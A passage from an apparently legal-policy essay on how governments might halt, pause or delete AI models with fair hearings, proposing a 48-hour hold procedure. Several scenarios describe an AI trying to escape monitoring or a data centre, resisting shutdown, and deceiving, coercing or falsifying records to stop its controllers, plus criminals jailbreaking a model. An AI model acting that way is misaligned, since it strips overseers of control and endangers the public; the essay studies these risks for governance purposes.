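The deletion gives the company a much stronger reason to hide something. If it learns on Monday that it must destroy a model on Friday, it may be tempted to keep a copy. The official can get a short ex parte order forbidding anyone to copy or move the weights, much like the restraining order Kennedy suggested for Good's house. Once that order is in force, the company can have its hearing.

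The ease of copying a model's weights is a strong argument for acting quickly before a theft, but sometimes the weights will already have been stolen, and the argument is then weak. Shutting down the developer's copy does not stop a thief's copy in another country, so the official would need some other reason to hurry.

### Milder steps

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will stop an incident. If someone is misusing a public model, officials could block that person's internet address or restrict their access, while an escaped AI agent might require much broader action. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows partial measures, such as limiting how fast a model answers, how much computing power it has and who can use it.

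In the hospital case, the developer could start by closing the criminals' accounts and blocking requests to break into networks. Blocking those requests would also block some honest security researchers, as Anthropic's new classifier did. The criminals might open new accounts within the hour. If the attacks then continued, the official would have a much better case for taking the whole model offline.

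The official could let the training run continue under closer guard but forbid the developer to release the model. That would give him the kind of control over timing that persuaded Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that fears about future Claude models were not urgent. A ban on release would not stop the model from escaping or being stolen during training, so an official who feared either would need better security or a pause in training.

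A milder measure than deletion is nearly always available. The company could put an encrypted copy on a disk, lock the disk in a safe and erase all other copies. The federal bill would require companies to preserve the weights even during a full shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which stop a dangerous process without demolishing the plant. An official who wanted to destroy a model before any hearing would have to explain why even a locked-up copy was too dangerous to keep for a few weeks.

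A reliable switch also makes it safer to hold a hearing first. The bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. If a company can stop its model in a minute, an official can spend a day on the hearing and still order a halt as soon as the danger grows. This works only if there is some warning, and when a thief copies the model's weights, the first sign of trouble may come too late.

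The government also could not easily complain about the cost of hearings, since it would be dealing with a few companies rather than thousands of welfare recipients. It might be short of experts who can evaluate a developer's reply, but it would need those experts anyway to decide whether to issue the order.

### Why this company?

An official who halts a model usually gets no money from it, so he lacks the financial motive that made Kennedy wary in *Good*, but he may have other motives. Lin found that the military blacklisting reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that the government was still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model in sensitive settings, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. The government may also be negotiating a contract with the developer or acting on a rival's complaint.

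Frazier usefully suggests checking whether the government treats similar companies alike. Other laboratories offered models with advanced cyber abilities in June, so if Commerce thought the restrictions were necessary, it should have been preparing to send them letters too. Commerce could have answered that it had evidence of a jailbreak only for Fable 5. Anthropic's reply that other models could find the same flaws was therefore important, and an official acting in good faith would have wanted to hear it before acting.

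Even an official with no grudge is likely to halt models too readily. If he waits and patients die, everyone will know that he waited. The loss from halting a harmless model falls on one company and its many customers, and nobody can prove that the feared disaster would not have happened. This is another reason for someone other than the official to hear the developer's side.

### What could happen in 48 hours

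Suppose that pausing the training run for two days would cost the developer $4 million. The official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model really was trying to escape its monitoring. If it was, he puts the chance that it gets out of the data centre in the next 48 hours at 1 in 1,000, and the damage if it does at $10 billion. If the developer's reply settles the question, the expected costs are:

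*waiting for the reply: 0.2 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $2 million*

*pausing at once: 0.8 × $4 million = $3.2 million*

The second sum uses 0.8 because the pause is wasted only if the alarm is false. On these figures, the official should wait.

Suppose an inspector finds that the data centre has an internet connection after all, which raises the chance of an escape to 1 in 100. The expected harm from waiting is then $20 million, and the official should pause the run at once. If an engineer can unplug the connection, the chance falls again and the official can wait.

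No court would decide a case this way, and the official would be guessing at most of the numbers. But the example shows that the important guess is how likely the model is to do harm before Wednesday. That chance may be low even if the model is very dangerous over its lifetime. The withdrawal is different because the criminals are already attacking hospitals, so waiting two more days could well allow more break-ins.

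### The case for listening first

Several facts about a large AI developer weaken the case for acting against it before a hearing. Officials know who runs the company and where its data centre is. The evidence is technical, and the company probably understands it best and can reply the same day.

Officials also risk getting used to acting first. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fears of catastrophic AI may normalise the use of emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue more broadly that many powers meant for crises have become "near-blank checks" for the executive, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

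The rules for AI are also still vague. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that in June the government applied criteria the public had never seen. A company can't comply in advance with an unpublished standard, so a hearing may be its first chance to learn what the government wants.

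The withdrawal would also affect millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the government needs a stronger justification when it cuts the public off from useful technology or bypasses the normal democratic process.

These are good reasons to be wary of broad powers, but Frazier's phrase is too strict a standard if it means that officials must wait for the disaster. A city can remove bad food before anyone falls ill, and *Hodel* let inspectors close a mine because of harm that was only imminent. If thieves have broken into a developer's network, officials should act before the thieves copy the weights. Frazier's warning applies much better to an official who says only that advanced AI might one day be catastrophic.

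Chachko and Linos acknowledge that the framework they propose in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* would expand emergency powers, but they describe it as restrictive and tailored. They are writing about emergencies in general, not AI. If they are right, Congress should define the emergency narrowly and limit how long an order lasts. Braver and Somin's history is a reason to doubt that such limits will hold, so a court would still need to enforce them.

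### The case for acting first

Representative Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is the most prominent defender of a federal power to halt AI systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), he argues that the government needs clear authority to shut down powerful AI systems because they can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before its current session ends.

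Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that the default course of AI development is highly likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). If they are right, the official is weighing a few days of a company's time against a loss that no later hearing could repair.

A hearing might also directly help a dangerous system by giving it more time to influence the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons a developer might fail to stop a rogue AI: the developer may be unwilling, it may be unable, the AI may have compromised its controls, or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. They add that a capable AI could cause any of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

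The size of the stakes is a strong argument for a short halt when there are specific signs of danger. Without such signs, the same argument would justify pausing every large training run at any time, without hearing from anyone. Under the cases, the government needs a reason why waiting a few days for a hearing would be dangerous in the particular case.

In practice, officials will usually have to contact the developer anyway, because it controls the quickest way to stop its own model. When they call to ask for a shutdown, they can also ask whether the company knows of any reason against it. Colgan and colleagues found that even cutting the electricity could fail, because officials might not know where the AI was running and backup power might keep it going. Half an hour on the phone is unlikely to determine whether the system escapes. If the developer doesn't answer, refuses to help, or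 is relying on records the system has falsified, officials have a good reason to go ahead without its reply.

### A hearing within days

The government could order a short halt to stop the immediate danger and hear the developer during it, instead of holding a full hearing first or imposing an open-ended shutdown. For example, if the testers' report on the training run reached the official at noon on Monday with evidence that the data centre was not secure, the official could pause the run and hear the developer before the pause ended.

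1. On Monday at noon, the official orders a 48-hour hold. A statute names her as the person who may do this, and she must identify a harm that could occur before Wednesday and that milder steps would not prevent. The company stops training, saves the latest copy and leaves it where it is. *Fuentes* supports the need for a narrow statute and an official's decision, *Goss* supports removing an immediate danger before the hearing, and *Good* supports trying milder steps first.

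2. On Monday afternoon, she sends the company the test transcripts, the settings the testers used and her reasons. *Loudermill* requires an explanation of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit's decisions on the Iranian group and Ralls support disclosing everything that is not classified.

3. By Tuesday evening, the company replies in writing. *Loudermill* and *Mathews* both accepted written replies. Someone who had no part in ordering the hold reads this one, as *Goldberg* required for welfare hearings and as Friendly would have put first on his list.

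4. On Wednesday at noon, the hold ends unless that person finds reasonable grounds to continue it and explains why. The standard comes from *Loudermill*. The 30-day limit on mining orders in *Hodel* is a precedent for letting the hold expire.

5. Within about two weeks, a judge or another neutral decision-maker holds a full hearing. Both sides call experts, and the government has to prove that the halt is still necessary. *Mitchell* supports putting the burden of proof on the side that wanted to act first, and both *Mitchell* and *Barchi* support holding the hearing promptly.

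No decision requires this exact sequence. *Loudermill* did not require a neutral reader for the first reply, and no case sets a two-week limit. The government could cite *Mallen*, where the Court accepted a delay of up to 90 days. But a grand jury had already indicted Mallen, while the developer would face only the government's own tests. The developer would therefore have a better claim than Mallen to a quick decision, unless independent testers had reached the same result as the government.

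The timetable is tight but realistic. Anthropic answered the main evidence against Fable 5 within hours, but going through the details took two weeks. A first reply can therefore deal with obvious mistakes, and the full hearing gives both sides time to repeat the tests.

Disclosure would also make people safer in many cases, because a developer needs to see a jailbreak to fix it. Officials may have to protect the source who reported the problem, but they will rarely need to hide the prompts from the company that built the model.

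The main weakness of a temporary hold is that officials can keep renewing it. The statute should therefore forbid a second hold based on the same evidence. Under the 48-hour plan, the government would have to justify every extension, and the model would come back if officials did nothing. The federal bill offers less protection because it sets no expiry date.

The timing of the hearing would depend on the order. If the data centre is secure, the official can send the company the evidence and read its reply before she pauses anything. If criminals are using the model to break into hospital systems and blocking their accounts has failed, she can take the model offline first and hear the company over the next two days. If she wants the weights deleted, she can forbid anyone to copy or use them before the hearing, but she should not have them destroyed until the full hearing is over.
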